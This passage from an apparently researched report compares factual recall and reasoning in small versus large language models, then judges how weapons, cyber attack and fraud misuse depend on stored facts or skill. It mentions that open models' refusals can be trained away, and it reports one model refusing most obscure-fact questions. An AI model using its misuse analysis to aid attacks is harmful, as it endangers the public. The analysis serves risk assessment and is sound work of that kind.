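The scoring rules affect how large the gap between small and large models appears. Li calculated that if each wrong answer loses a point and scores can go negative, each tenfold increase in size adds 29.5 points instead of 15.9. The predicted gap between 3B and 300B would then be about 59 points instead of 32, although the line fits less well (R² 0.83). The right scoring depends on what the answers are for. A wrong answer does little harm to someone who can check it, but may be worse than a refusal for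 someone who can't.

### Small and large models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training text. Li publishes scores for several such groups. The table gives the percentage of points each model earned.

| Model | Parameters | Overall | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1B | 20.4 | 48 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
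| Gemma 3 | 4B | 33.0 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 40.0 | 94 | 48 | 24 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 46.5 | 98 | 64 | 36 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B | 39.2 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 52.2 | 99 | 81 | 57 | 22 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20B | 43.5 | 95 | 64 | 26 | 7 |
| gpt-oss | 120B | 56.4 | 98 | 85 | 63 | 31 |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | undisclosed | 45.9 | 98 | 75 | 41 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | undisclosed | 55.5 | 99 | 89 | 65 | 25 |
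| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 75.8 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 80 |

The larger model scores higher in every group, and the gap is widest on moderately to very obscure facts. The Gemma comparison is the most convincing because the smaller Gemma models almost never refuse to answer, so refusals can't explain their lower scores. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini refuse most of the hard questions they don't answer correctly, so they may have stored somewhat more facts than their scores suggest.

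Larger models do not always score higher. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8%, while the company's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 60.1%. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, V4 Pro scored 77.3% and V4 Flash 73.0%, so the larger model did better, as expected.

Results on a different test, OpenAI's set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, give some support. SimpleQA has no tiers that depend on landmark models. Li collected developers' self-reported scores for ten open models, leaving out any obtained with search. Size explained 90% of the variation in these scores, about as much as on his own questions. Ten models is a small sample, though, and developers publish SimpleQA scores mostly for their larger models, so the result is weak evidence about models with a few billion parameters.

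Size predicted scores less well on tests that also require reasoning. It explained about 70% of the variation in scores on MMLU, the broad exam on which small models have improved so much, and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models contain blocks of parameters called experts, and a router selects a few of them to process each token. These models therefore have two parameter counts. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones.

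Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's set, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. This is probably because facts are stored across all the experts. The expert that holds a given fact can be inactive for most of a text, as long as the router selects it when the fact is needed.

Sturb and LawrenceC think the contrast between 67% and 41% exaggerates the difference. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a line fitted to such a narrow range will explain less of the variation even if the underlying relationship is equally strong. Using the first version's data, they found that predictions of total parameters were typically off by a factor of 1.49 and predictions of active parameters by 1.69.

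The results for individual models are clearer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3 billion active parameters, scored 44.8%, close to the 46.6% of the conventional Qwen3-32B. Li's line predicts 48% for a 30B model and 32% for a 3B one. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with about 4 billion active parameters, scored 45.2%, far closer to the conventional 31B version (47.0%) than to Gemma 3 4B (33.0%). Together with Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment on invented biographies, these results are good evidence that total parameter count matters. A model that runs as fast as a 3B model may therefore know as much as one ten times larger, so anyone who treats small size as a safeguard has to count all the parameters, including inactive ones.

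### Do newer models know more at the same size?

If developers were learning to store more facts in each parameter, small models' lack of factual knowledge would be temporary. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, fitting their scores to both size and release date to estimate how much scores improve per month when size stays the same.

The estimated rise in scores was 0.0013 a month, or about 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so the rise is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li compared it with what the Densing Law would imply for recall. In this set of models, a tenfold increase in size adds 14.9 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. If progress were equivalent to a doubling in size every 3.5 months, scores would rise by about 1.29 points a month, or 0.0129. The observed rise was a tenth of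 that.

For example, Mistral 7B, from September 2023, scored 37.6%. Qwen 3.5 9B, from 2026, scored 44.1% with reasoning on. The predicted rate would have added at least 36 points over that period, but the score rose by only 6.5, and nearly 2 of those points come from the newer model's larger size.

Converting a doubling of size into points on Li's test is reasonable, because the observed and predicted rates are in the same units and rescaling the test would change both equally. But the comparison has other weaknesses. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the Densing Law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts, so Li refuted a popular reading of the law and not the law itself. The law also describes the best capability density reached at each date, whereas his line follows the average model. Finally, the law's doubling rate is doubtful even for reasoning, which makes it easier to refute.

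Li's conclusion that factual capacity "does not compress" is stronger than his data support. At the best estimate of 0.0013 a month, a year of progress has about the same effect as a 28% increase in size, and at the top of the confidence interval, nearly the same effect as a doubling. When he left out the six smallest models, the estimate rose to 0.0020 and came closer to significance (p = 0.06). His results rule out the very fast improvement seen on some reasoning tests, but not slower improvement that would matter over several years.

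The lack of rapid improvement is nevertheless one of the firmer findings. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, without the reasoning versions, without the open landmark models, and with both ways of treating negative scores. The trend always stayed within 0.004 a month of zero. Li also ran a similar analysis on developers' published scores for other tests, which avoids the conversion. At a fixed model size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month, MMLU scores by 0.6, and SimpleQA scores by 0.03, the last again based on only ten models.

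### Refusals, guesses and untested subjects

A closed-book score can understate a model's stored knowledge if the model declines to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li thinks most of the drop in score comes from the increase in refusals, though he can't prove that Sonnet 4 still holds the facts. This matters a great deal for open models, because users can train them to stop refusing.

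Lucky guesses can also make scores too high. SmolLM2-360M, a tiny model from Hugging Face, earned 18% of the points on the seventh tier, slightly more than GPT-5, but it gave wrong answers to 82% of those questions, so it was guessing at everything. Small models' scores on the hardest tiers are therefore poor evidence of what they know, and the real gap in knowledge between small and large models may be wider than the gap in scores.

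The questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. Of the 600 in the top three tiers, 259 are about computer scientists, and most of the rest are about founding dates, geography, films and art. None of the questions covers a hazardous subject.

Li's own analysis suggests that a model's overall score is a poor guide to its knowledge of any single topic. He compared how often models knew a fact with how prominent its subject was. Models did better than expected on the founding years of journals, which he attributes to the dense publication data in citations. They did much worse than expected on the founding years of towns, which often appear only in the history section of a Wikipedia article. They recognised programming-language researchers in 44% of cases and computer-architecture researchers in 18%, although the second group had more citations on average. He thinks the deciding factor is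 how many documents state the fact in a usable form, but he did not measure this directly.

The same applies within a subject. Models knew the names of prominent places and institutions in 73% of cases but their founding years in only 47%, because most pages that mention a famous bridge don't mention when it opened. A model could therefore seem familiar with a technical field because it knows the names and general ideas, yet still lack the details. Parameter counts and scores on questions about museums are not enough to determine whether that is true of a dangerous subject.

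### Facts a model holds but does not state

A model may fail to produce a fact it has stored, even when it is trying to answer correctly. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of measures of a model's knowledge. One used the probabilities the model gave to different answers. The other used a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. Across three models, the classifier found more knowledge than any of the probability-based measures, with an average relative gap of 40%.

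Step-by-step reasoning recovers some of these facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so any difference must come from how well it retrieves what it has stored.

The study used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates. No search was available. With one attempt per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions right without reasoning and 27.9% with it. On EntityQuestions, reasoning raised its score from 45.7% to 56.9%.

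The researchers also drew up to 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The advantage of reasoning often grew with the number of answers drawn. It should have shrunk if reasoning only made already likely answers more likely, so reasoning must also bring out answers that the model would otherwise almost never give.

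Breaking a question into parts explains little of the gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones. Gekhman and colleagues found two other causes, which they tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which was most of the gain that real reasoning gave. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the length mattered, not just being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

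The second cause is that related facts help the model recall the one it needs. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right name. The researchers extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model answered correctly, but failed when they supplied meaningless text of similar length instead. Across both sets of questions, supplying such facts produced most of the gain from reasoning when the model had many attempts.

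Recall of this kind often fails when the model invents the intermediate facts. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

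Li found a much smaller benefit. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, roughly what a model would gain from being 40% larger. It helped in 18 pairs, and the results ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3.

The two findings are compatible. Li's score is an average over seven tiers, and reasoning can hardly help models on the first two, where they are already near 100%, or on the seventh, where they mostly lack the facts. Some models also refuse more often when they reason, which lowers their scores on his test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one model on which Gekhman and colleagues ran their detailed experiments, gains 8.1 points with reasoning in Li's figures, and its score on the fifth tier rises from 39% to 66%. Some of that gain may come from guessing more, because Sturb and LawrenceC found that this model refuses much less with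 reasoning switched on.

It is unclear how much reasoning helps the smallest models. Of the three models Gekhman and colleagues tested, the weakest, Qwen3-32B, gained the most, but it is slightly too large to count as a small model. In Li's results, GPT-5 nano gained only 0.7 points. Reasoning can only recover facts that a model has stored, and the smallest models may have fewer of them.

The figures for 100 attempts also overstate the practical benefit, because a user who doesn't know the answer has to pick the right one from the list. When the researchers kept only attempts in which every recalled fact was true, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 27.9% to 31.3%. They had to check those facts with a web search.

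## How much reasoning ability fits into a small model?

Li found that models of a given size have barely improved at recalling facts since 2023. Over the same period, small models have become far better at mathematics and programming. This improvement is the main evidence for the claim that reasoning needs few parameters, and the best-known measurement of the improvement is the Densing Law.

### How the Densing Law measures progress

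Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed the law after comparing 29 open models. They work at Tsinghua University and at ModelBest, a Chinese company that develops small models. They ask how large a model from a standard reference family would have to be to get the same score as the model they are rating. That size is the model's effective parameter count, and

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

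A 4B model that scores as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

The researchers estimated effective size from two fitted curves. For the first, they trained six models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters on varying amounts of text, then measured how improbable each one found a set of worked answers to benchmark questions. This error, or loss, falls as models grow and see more text:

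L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Models this small mostly score no better than chance on the benchmarks, so the researchers used larger models from ModelBest's MiniCPM-3 series to fit the second curve, which converts loss into a score. To rate a new model, they used both curves in reverse, converting its score into a loss and then the loss into the size of a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

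The measurements used five benchmarks. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, BBH tests logic, MATH consists of mathematics problems, and HumanEval and MBPP test the writing of short programs. On these benchmarks, Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma 2 9B and ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3.

The researchers fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density reached at each date. It rose by about 0.0073 a day, so the record density doubled every 95 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.0073). They also quote 3.3 months, which comes from rounding the slope to 0.007. The more familiar figure of 3.5 months comes from a later version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, that version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025.

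The method has several weak points. The reference models behind the first curve all had fewer than a billion parameters, so an effective size of 12B is more than ten times larger than any of them. Xiao and colleagues checked their predictions on larger models only for the second curve. That curve flattens near the top of a benchmark, where a difference of one or two points can greatly change the estimated size. The researchers also acknowledge that some developers train on material resembling the benchmarks, which inflates density. ModelBest also has an interest in the result, since one of the densest models is its own.

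The law leaves out two things that matter more for reasoning. Xiao and colleagues rated only base models, before any later training on worked problems, and most of the recent gains in reasoning come from that training. They also measured ability per parameter and ignored how much computation a model uses for each answer. A small model can make up for its size by writing thousands of tokens before it answers, and the researchers suggest that a future version of the law should use computation instead of parameters.

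Xiao and colleagues also found that shrinking a large model usually lowers its density. Meta made its 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models from an 8B model by removing parts of the network and training the remainder on the larger model's outputs, and both were less dense than the original. Gemma 2 9B was the only compressed model in the comparison that was denser than the model it was made from. They suspect that developers had not trained the small models for long enough. VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released in June 2026, is a test of what much more careful training can do.

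### How VibeThinker-3B learned to reason

Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an existing base model for programming, and added no parameters. All the gains came from four stages of further training.

In the first stage, the model imitated solutions by stronger "teacher" models. The team began with mathematics problems that had reliable answers and programming problems that had reliable tests, then generated variations on them. The teacher models solved each new problem several times, and the team treated the majority answer as correct. It discarded solutions with wrong answers or failing code and kept several different correct solutions to each problem, with all the intermediate steps.

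The model trained on the whole collection five times, then twice more on a harder selection. Every solution in that selection was at least 5,000 tokens long, and the team's earlier 1.5B model had failed each problem in at least six of eight attempts. The team saved copies of the model at intervals during training. For each subject they picked the copy that found the most valid solutions, and they merged the chosen copies into one model. They wanted a variety of solutions because the next stage can only strengthen solutions that the model already finds some of the time.

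That next stage was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempted each problem several times, and software checked the attempts by comparing final answers or running the code. Training then made the successful attempts more probable. It gave the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, because there is little left to learn from problems it always solves and no successful attempt to reinforce on those it always fails. The model worked through mathematics, then code, then science, with a limit of about 64,000 tokens per attempt. A separate phase in mathematics rewarded short correct solutions more than long ones.

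Training on one subject after another can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. The team therefore saved a version after each subject and collected correct solutions from all of them. In the self-distillation stage, they trained a single model on this collection, favouring solutions to which the model still assigned a fairly low probability, because it had most to learn from those. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions about format, length and wording.

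The method is cheap for anyone who already has a base model. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* that post-training the earlier 1.5B model cost $7,800, for about 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 processors. That training raised its score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 4.3% to 74.4%. The $7,800 does not include the cost of pretraining the base model. The 3B model also required teacher models that somebody had to build.

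### Scores on contests and on science questions

The table compares VibeThinker-3B with five other open models, using Xu and colleagues' published figures. AIME26 is the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench test competitive programming. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

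| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 73.6 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 14.4 | 81.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 93.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
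| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |

The 3B model performs about as well on contest mathematics as DeepSeek V3.2, which is more than 200 times larger. It trails by 1.9 points on IMO-AnswerBench, or about eight problems out of 400. AIME26 has too few questions to separate the two models, since each question is worth 3.3 points.

On GPQA-Diamond, the 3B model scored 12 points below DeepSeek V3.2 and nearly 22 below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 91.9%. The same imbalance was larger in the 1.5B model. It beat the January 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, another 671B model, by 74.4% to 70.0% on AIME 2025, but scored 46.7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%.

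Xu and colleagues also tested using more computation per question. The model wrote 32 solutions, extracted five key claims from each, and tried to verify or refute every claim. A solution's weight was the fraction of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim in five cut the weight to about a third. The final answer was the one with the greatest total weight. This procedure raised the score on AIME26 from 94.3% to 97.1%, which halved the errors, and on IMO-AnswerBench from 76.4% to 80.6%. It added only 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, removing about a tenth of the errors.

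### How far the scores can be trusted

The developers ran all of these tests on VibeThinker-3B themselves but took most of the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, which may have used different settings. Settings can change a score a great deal. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B scores 36.8% on AIME 2025 in the Weibo team's 2025 tables, but 22.0% in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested every model with identical prompts and settings. A lead of a few points over a copied score is therefore weak evidence that a model is better.

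The benchmark version can also differ. According to Xu and colleagues, developers use two versions of LiveCodeBench v6, one with 131 problems and one with 454, and models generally score higher on the longer one. They tested the 1.5B model on the shorter one, where it scored 51.1%. If the 3B model was tested on the longer one, its score of 80.2% overstates the improvement.

Benchmark questions may also have leaked into the training data. The team removed training text that shared word sequences with the benchmarks, but this kind of filter misses reworded or translated questions. For the 1.5B model, they also argued that its base model was released in September 2024, before AIME 2025 took place. That rules out leaks of AIME 2025 questions in pretraining, but not in the worked problems the team added later.

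A test on fresh LeetCode programming contests is better evidence. The contests ran from 25 April to 31 May 2026, and the team published its report on 15 June. VibeThinker-3B passed on 123 of 128 attempts, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But the 128 attempts covered only 32 problems, with four tries at each. Four of the five failures came in one contest, where seven of the other thirteen models also passed exactly 12 of 16 attempts, so one hard problem probably stopped most of these models.

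The same ranking puts the 3B model 12 passes ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though few of the companies that use Opus for everyday software work would want to replace it with the 3B model. A contest problem states everything the solver needs in a few paragraphs, and the solver submits one short program. Practical programming usually means reading a large body of existing code, working out what somebody wants, and recovering from mistakes over many steps. None of the report's tests involve this kind of work, so its scores don't show whether a 3B model could do it.

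The training method has the same limitation, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable check on every attempt. Mathematics and code are unusual in allowing this. Checking thousands of proposed experiments, for example, would take too long.

### Why a search might take less room than a list

Xu and colleagues explain their results with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that verifiable reasoning compresses into a small core of reusable procedures, while knowledge needs coverage, meaning room for each separate fact, concept and unusual case. They group general-purpose competence with knowledge, so they do not claim that a 3B model can reason well about everything.

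An exercise that Zhu and colleagues used shows how much room a reusable procedure can save. The model receives a string of additions and multiplications on whole numbers from 0 to 22 and must give the remainder after dividing the result by 23. An expression with 24 operations contains 25 numbers, which allows about 10^34 combinations. No model could store that many answers. But addition and multiplication each have only 23 × 23 = 529 possible pairs of inputs, and a table of results for either one contains about 2,400 bits. A model that holds these two tables and a procedure for working through an expression can solve every case.

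A model can also check its own steps in mathematics, because the problem states the conditions that an answer must meet. A mistake takes extra time but need not make the final answer wrong. A model that misremembers a date has nothing in the question to check it against. This probably explains why 32 attempts per question halved the errors on AIME26 but helped so little on GPQA-Diamond.

The evidence for the hypothesis is less convincing than the explanation, because the gap on GPQA-Diamond does not closely follow model size. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by six points with only a billion more parameters, and Microsoft's 14B Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus comes within a point of DeepSeek V3.2. In Li's analysis, size explained only about half the variation in GPQA-Diamond scores. Weibo's team built VibeThinker-3B on a programming model and trained it mainly on problems with checkable answers, so part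 of its weakness in science may come from those choices.

GPQA-Diamond also measures reasoning. The 1.5B model's base version scored 16.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score rose by 30 points after training aimed at mathematics and code, which is unlikely to have taught it enough chemistry and biology to explain the gain. Much of the gain must have come from better reasoning about the options, or simply from giving answers in the right form. The 3B model scored 70.2% in June 2026, close to the 71.5% that the much larger DeepSeek R1 scored seventeen months earlier. Multiple-choice science questions are therefore a weaker example of what small models can't do than the hypothesis suggests.

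On OJBench, VibeThinker-3B is 10 points behind DeepSeek V3.2 and 16 behind GLM-5, even though contest programming requires few obscure facts and a computer can check every answer. Either some verifiable reasoning needs a larger model, or the team's training covered this kind of problem less well. One model's scores aren't enough to tell which. Controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing at a time, are more informative.

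### Running the same layers more than once

Looped models run text through the same layers several times, so researchers can change the amount of computation while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Zhu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, built two such models, called Ouro. One has 1.4B parameters in 24 layers and the other has 2.6B in 48, and both pass text through their layers four times.

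The researchers tested whether looping increases storage by repeating Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on the details of 20,000 to 500,000 people. Ordinary and looped models both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

The arithmetic exercise gave a very different result. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the longest expressions, which had 24 operations.

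| Distinct layers | Passed through once | Looped to make 12 layers of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 34.8 | – |

The model that ran its three layers four times had about a quarter of the parameters of the 12-layer model and did the same amount of computation, but it was far more accurate. A likely reason is that evaluating a nested expression means applying the same tables at every level. A looped model can learn the tables once and reuse them, while an ordinary model may have to learn them again in several layers.

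The full-sized Ouro models show a similar split between mathematics and knowledge. Before any reasoning training, the 2.6B model scored 90.9% on a set of 500 MATH problems, against 62.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. On MMLU it scored slightly lower, 74.6% against 76.6%. The developers filled Ouro's later training stages with mathematics, code and worked answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looping. After both models were trained to write out their reasoning, Qwen3-8B led by 66.7% to 50.3% on AIME 2025 and by 59.1% to 52.7% on GPQA. Looping seems to give a small model some of the reasoning ability of a larger one, without closing the gap on every test.

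Adding more loops through the model's layers does not keep improving its reasoning. The reasoning version of the 2.6B model, which was trained with four loops, scored 3% on AIME 2024 with one loop, 70% with three, and 39% with eight.

Zhu and colleagues also tested other developers' small models. On a larger set of 448 GPQA questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0%, Qwen3-4B 54.5% and Qwen3-8B 59.1%. None of the seven small models in the comparison scored above 5.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts in many disciplines, and Qwen3-8B did worse than Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers ran these tests in the second half of 2025, and newer small models may do better.

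### Combining facts without writing down the steps

Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic needed only a few small tables, but many real problems require a model to combine facts from a much larger store. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how large a model must be to do that without writing out any steps. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, the model has to recognise that A is the grandfather of C, although no training text states it.

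The researchers trained small models from scratch on networks of facts written as triples. Hidden rules, such as the one about grandfathers, determined some of the facts. They replaced names with random numbers so that a model couldn't guess from the wording. They held back some of the facts that followed from the rules and tested each model on 1,000 questions about them, with ten options each.

For each network of facts, there was a smallest model size that could reach the best achievable result with enough training. Larger models could match that result but not beat it, and they often got worse if trained too long. The researchers then changed the networks one feature at a time. More facts, more entities and more kinds of relation all raised this minimum size. The number of rules made little difference, which supports one part of Xu and colleagues' hypothesis, but applying the rules to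 more facts required a larger model.

To predict the size, Wang and colleagues devised a measure that they call graph search entropy. It adds up, over all the entities in a network, how uncertain the next step would be for somebody wandering along its links at random:

H(G) = N_e × (log λ + H^r)

N_e is the number of entities, λ reflects how many onward paths the network offers, and H^r is the uncertainty about which kind of relation comes next. The smallest sufficient size rose linearly with this entropy (R² = 0.85), by about 124 parameters per extra bit, which gives the headline figure of 0.008 bits per parameter. The fitted line also came close to the smallest sufficient size for a real network of 310,116 facts from the Freebase database.

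That figure is about 250 times smaller than the 2 bits per parameter that models can store. Wang and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li counted the information in a set of facts, whereas graph search entropy describes how hard it is to find a path through them, so the ratio does not show that reasoning needs 250 times as many parameters as memory. Wang and colleagues also think the meanings of real names would help a model, so a network of facts written in ordinary language should need no more parameters than their line predicts.

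The experiment also covers only reasoning done entirely inside the model. VibeThinker-3B works through a problem over thousands of tokens and can write down intermediate results and read them back, so it doesn't have to find the whole path at once. The limit of 0.008 bits per parameter therefore doesn't apply to models that write out their steps, and doesn't show that they must be large.

Small models are at a greater disadvantage when a problem needs several rare facts, even if they write out their steps. On the fourth tier of Li's test, the 309B MiMo-V2-Flash recalled 81% of the facts and the 3B version of Llama 3.2 recalled 7%. If a problem required five facts that obscure, and recalling one had no effect on recalling the others, the larger model would get all five right about 35% of the time and the smaller one about twice in a million attempts.

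## Which kinds of misuse depend on stored facts, and which on skill?

Small models' difficulty in combining obscure facts matters only for misuse that requires such facts. Someone misusing a language model may need it to state facts that are hard to find, solve a problem with many steps, correct its work when a machine reports a failed attempt, or persuade somebody. A lack of stored knowledge directly hinders only the recall of facts, although most real tasks require more than one of these.

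*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a collection of risk tests for current models, lists reasoning, planning and code generation as the abilities a model needs for autonomous cyber attacks. For biology and chemistry, it tests hazardous knowledge together with reasoning, and it has a separate test on finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's risk study of its gpt-oss models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gives knowledge more weight, attributing many harmful capabilities to "synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning".

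| Misuse | Rare facts the model must supply | Multi-step problem solving | Time until the user knows whether an attempt worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Many, including practical detail | Considerable | Days or weeks, often with an unclear result |
| Chemical weapons | Some | Moderate | Hours or days, with the right equipment |
| Cyber attack | Few, because documentation is available | A great deal | Seconds or minutes |
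| Fraud | Very few | Little | Hours or days, but with many targets at once |

These entries are judgements about typical cases, and there are exceptions. An attack on unusual industrial equipment, for example, may depend on details that few web pages contain.

### Fraud and chemistry

Missing knowledge offers little protection against fraud. The fraud category in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 501B open-weight model, covers scam scripts, false documents, impersonation and the manipulation of real people or institutions. These tasks require fluent writing and a sense of what people find plausible, and ordinary training text is full of examples of both. The fraudster supplies the facts about the target, and can send thousands of messages and keep the versions that get replies or payments. Small models may still be less persuasive than large ones, but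 Reflection AI's fraud tests do not measure this. They score only whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

Chemical weapons depend on both stored facts and skill. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, divide the process into obtaining materials, making the compound, purifying it, transporting it and using it. They point out that a person would have to do most of this outside a regulated laboratory and without attracting attention, which makes even well-documented chemistry harder. A model can supply facts for each stage, but not the equipment or practical skill.

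Facts about dangerous substances are also not necessarily rare. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* reports a test of twelve open-weight models on the structures of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic chemicals. The test measured perplexity, which is lower for text that a model predicts more easily. Every model had lower average perplexity on the toxic structures, perhaps because people write more about them. A model can recognise a structure without knowing how to make the compound, but the result counts against assuming that small models lose dangerous facts first simply because they are dangerous.

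### Why cyber work resembles verifiable reasoning

An attacker can quickly find out whether an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, works by trying it on a test machine. Testers use this quick feedback in capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. In Reflection AI's tests, each model worked without human help and could issue up to 1,000 commands. A challenge counted as solved only when the model produced the exact string.

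Developers can therefore train small models on hacking challenges much as they already do on contest programming. The model can also read much of what it doesn't know, because manuals, source code and error messages are text that can go into the context window. Some of Reflection AI's challenges supplied the target's source code, while in others the model had to probe the system to learn how it behaved.

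Automatic checking also lets a user make up for a weak model by running it many times. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 0.92

and the program identifies the one that worked. If a model wrote 50 laboratory protocols and each had a 5% chance of being right, the list would probably contain a good one too, but somebody would have to find it by trying them at the bench.

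Repeated attempts do not help when a model's chance of success is close to zero. Most of the models that Reflection AI tested solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy challenges and between half and two-thirds of the 21 medium ones. They solved only one to six of the 14 hard ones, and only one model solved the single expert challenge. Repeated attempts are also riskier on real systems than on practice ones, because a failed attempt may alert a defender.

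### Why laboratory biology gives poor feedback

Li and colleagues describe work on a biological agent as a loop of designing, building, testing and learning from the result. Programmers work in a similar loop, but each round in a laboratory takes much longer and uses up materials. The result may also be hard to interpret, because a failed experiment often does not show whether the fault lay in the plan, the materials or the way somebody handled them.

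Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. The article describes working out why a delicate experiment failed as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. To help with this, a model needs some of the tacit knowledge that researchers rarely write down, and it has to reason from a user's description that may leave out the detail that matters.

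Some biology is done on a computer and gives fast feedback. Reflection AI's evaluation included a DNA design task in which a program checks each answer against four rules. Its own model, Beam, passed 23 of 28 completed attempts and solved all ten targets at least once in three tries. Eleven of the 13 models tested also solved all ten. Passing the checks does not show that a design would work in a laboratory, and the task had only ten targets. But the result suggests that small models may become useful for computational biology sooner than for laboratory work, because developers can train them on problems that software can check.

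### What WMDP measures

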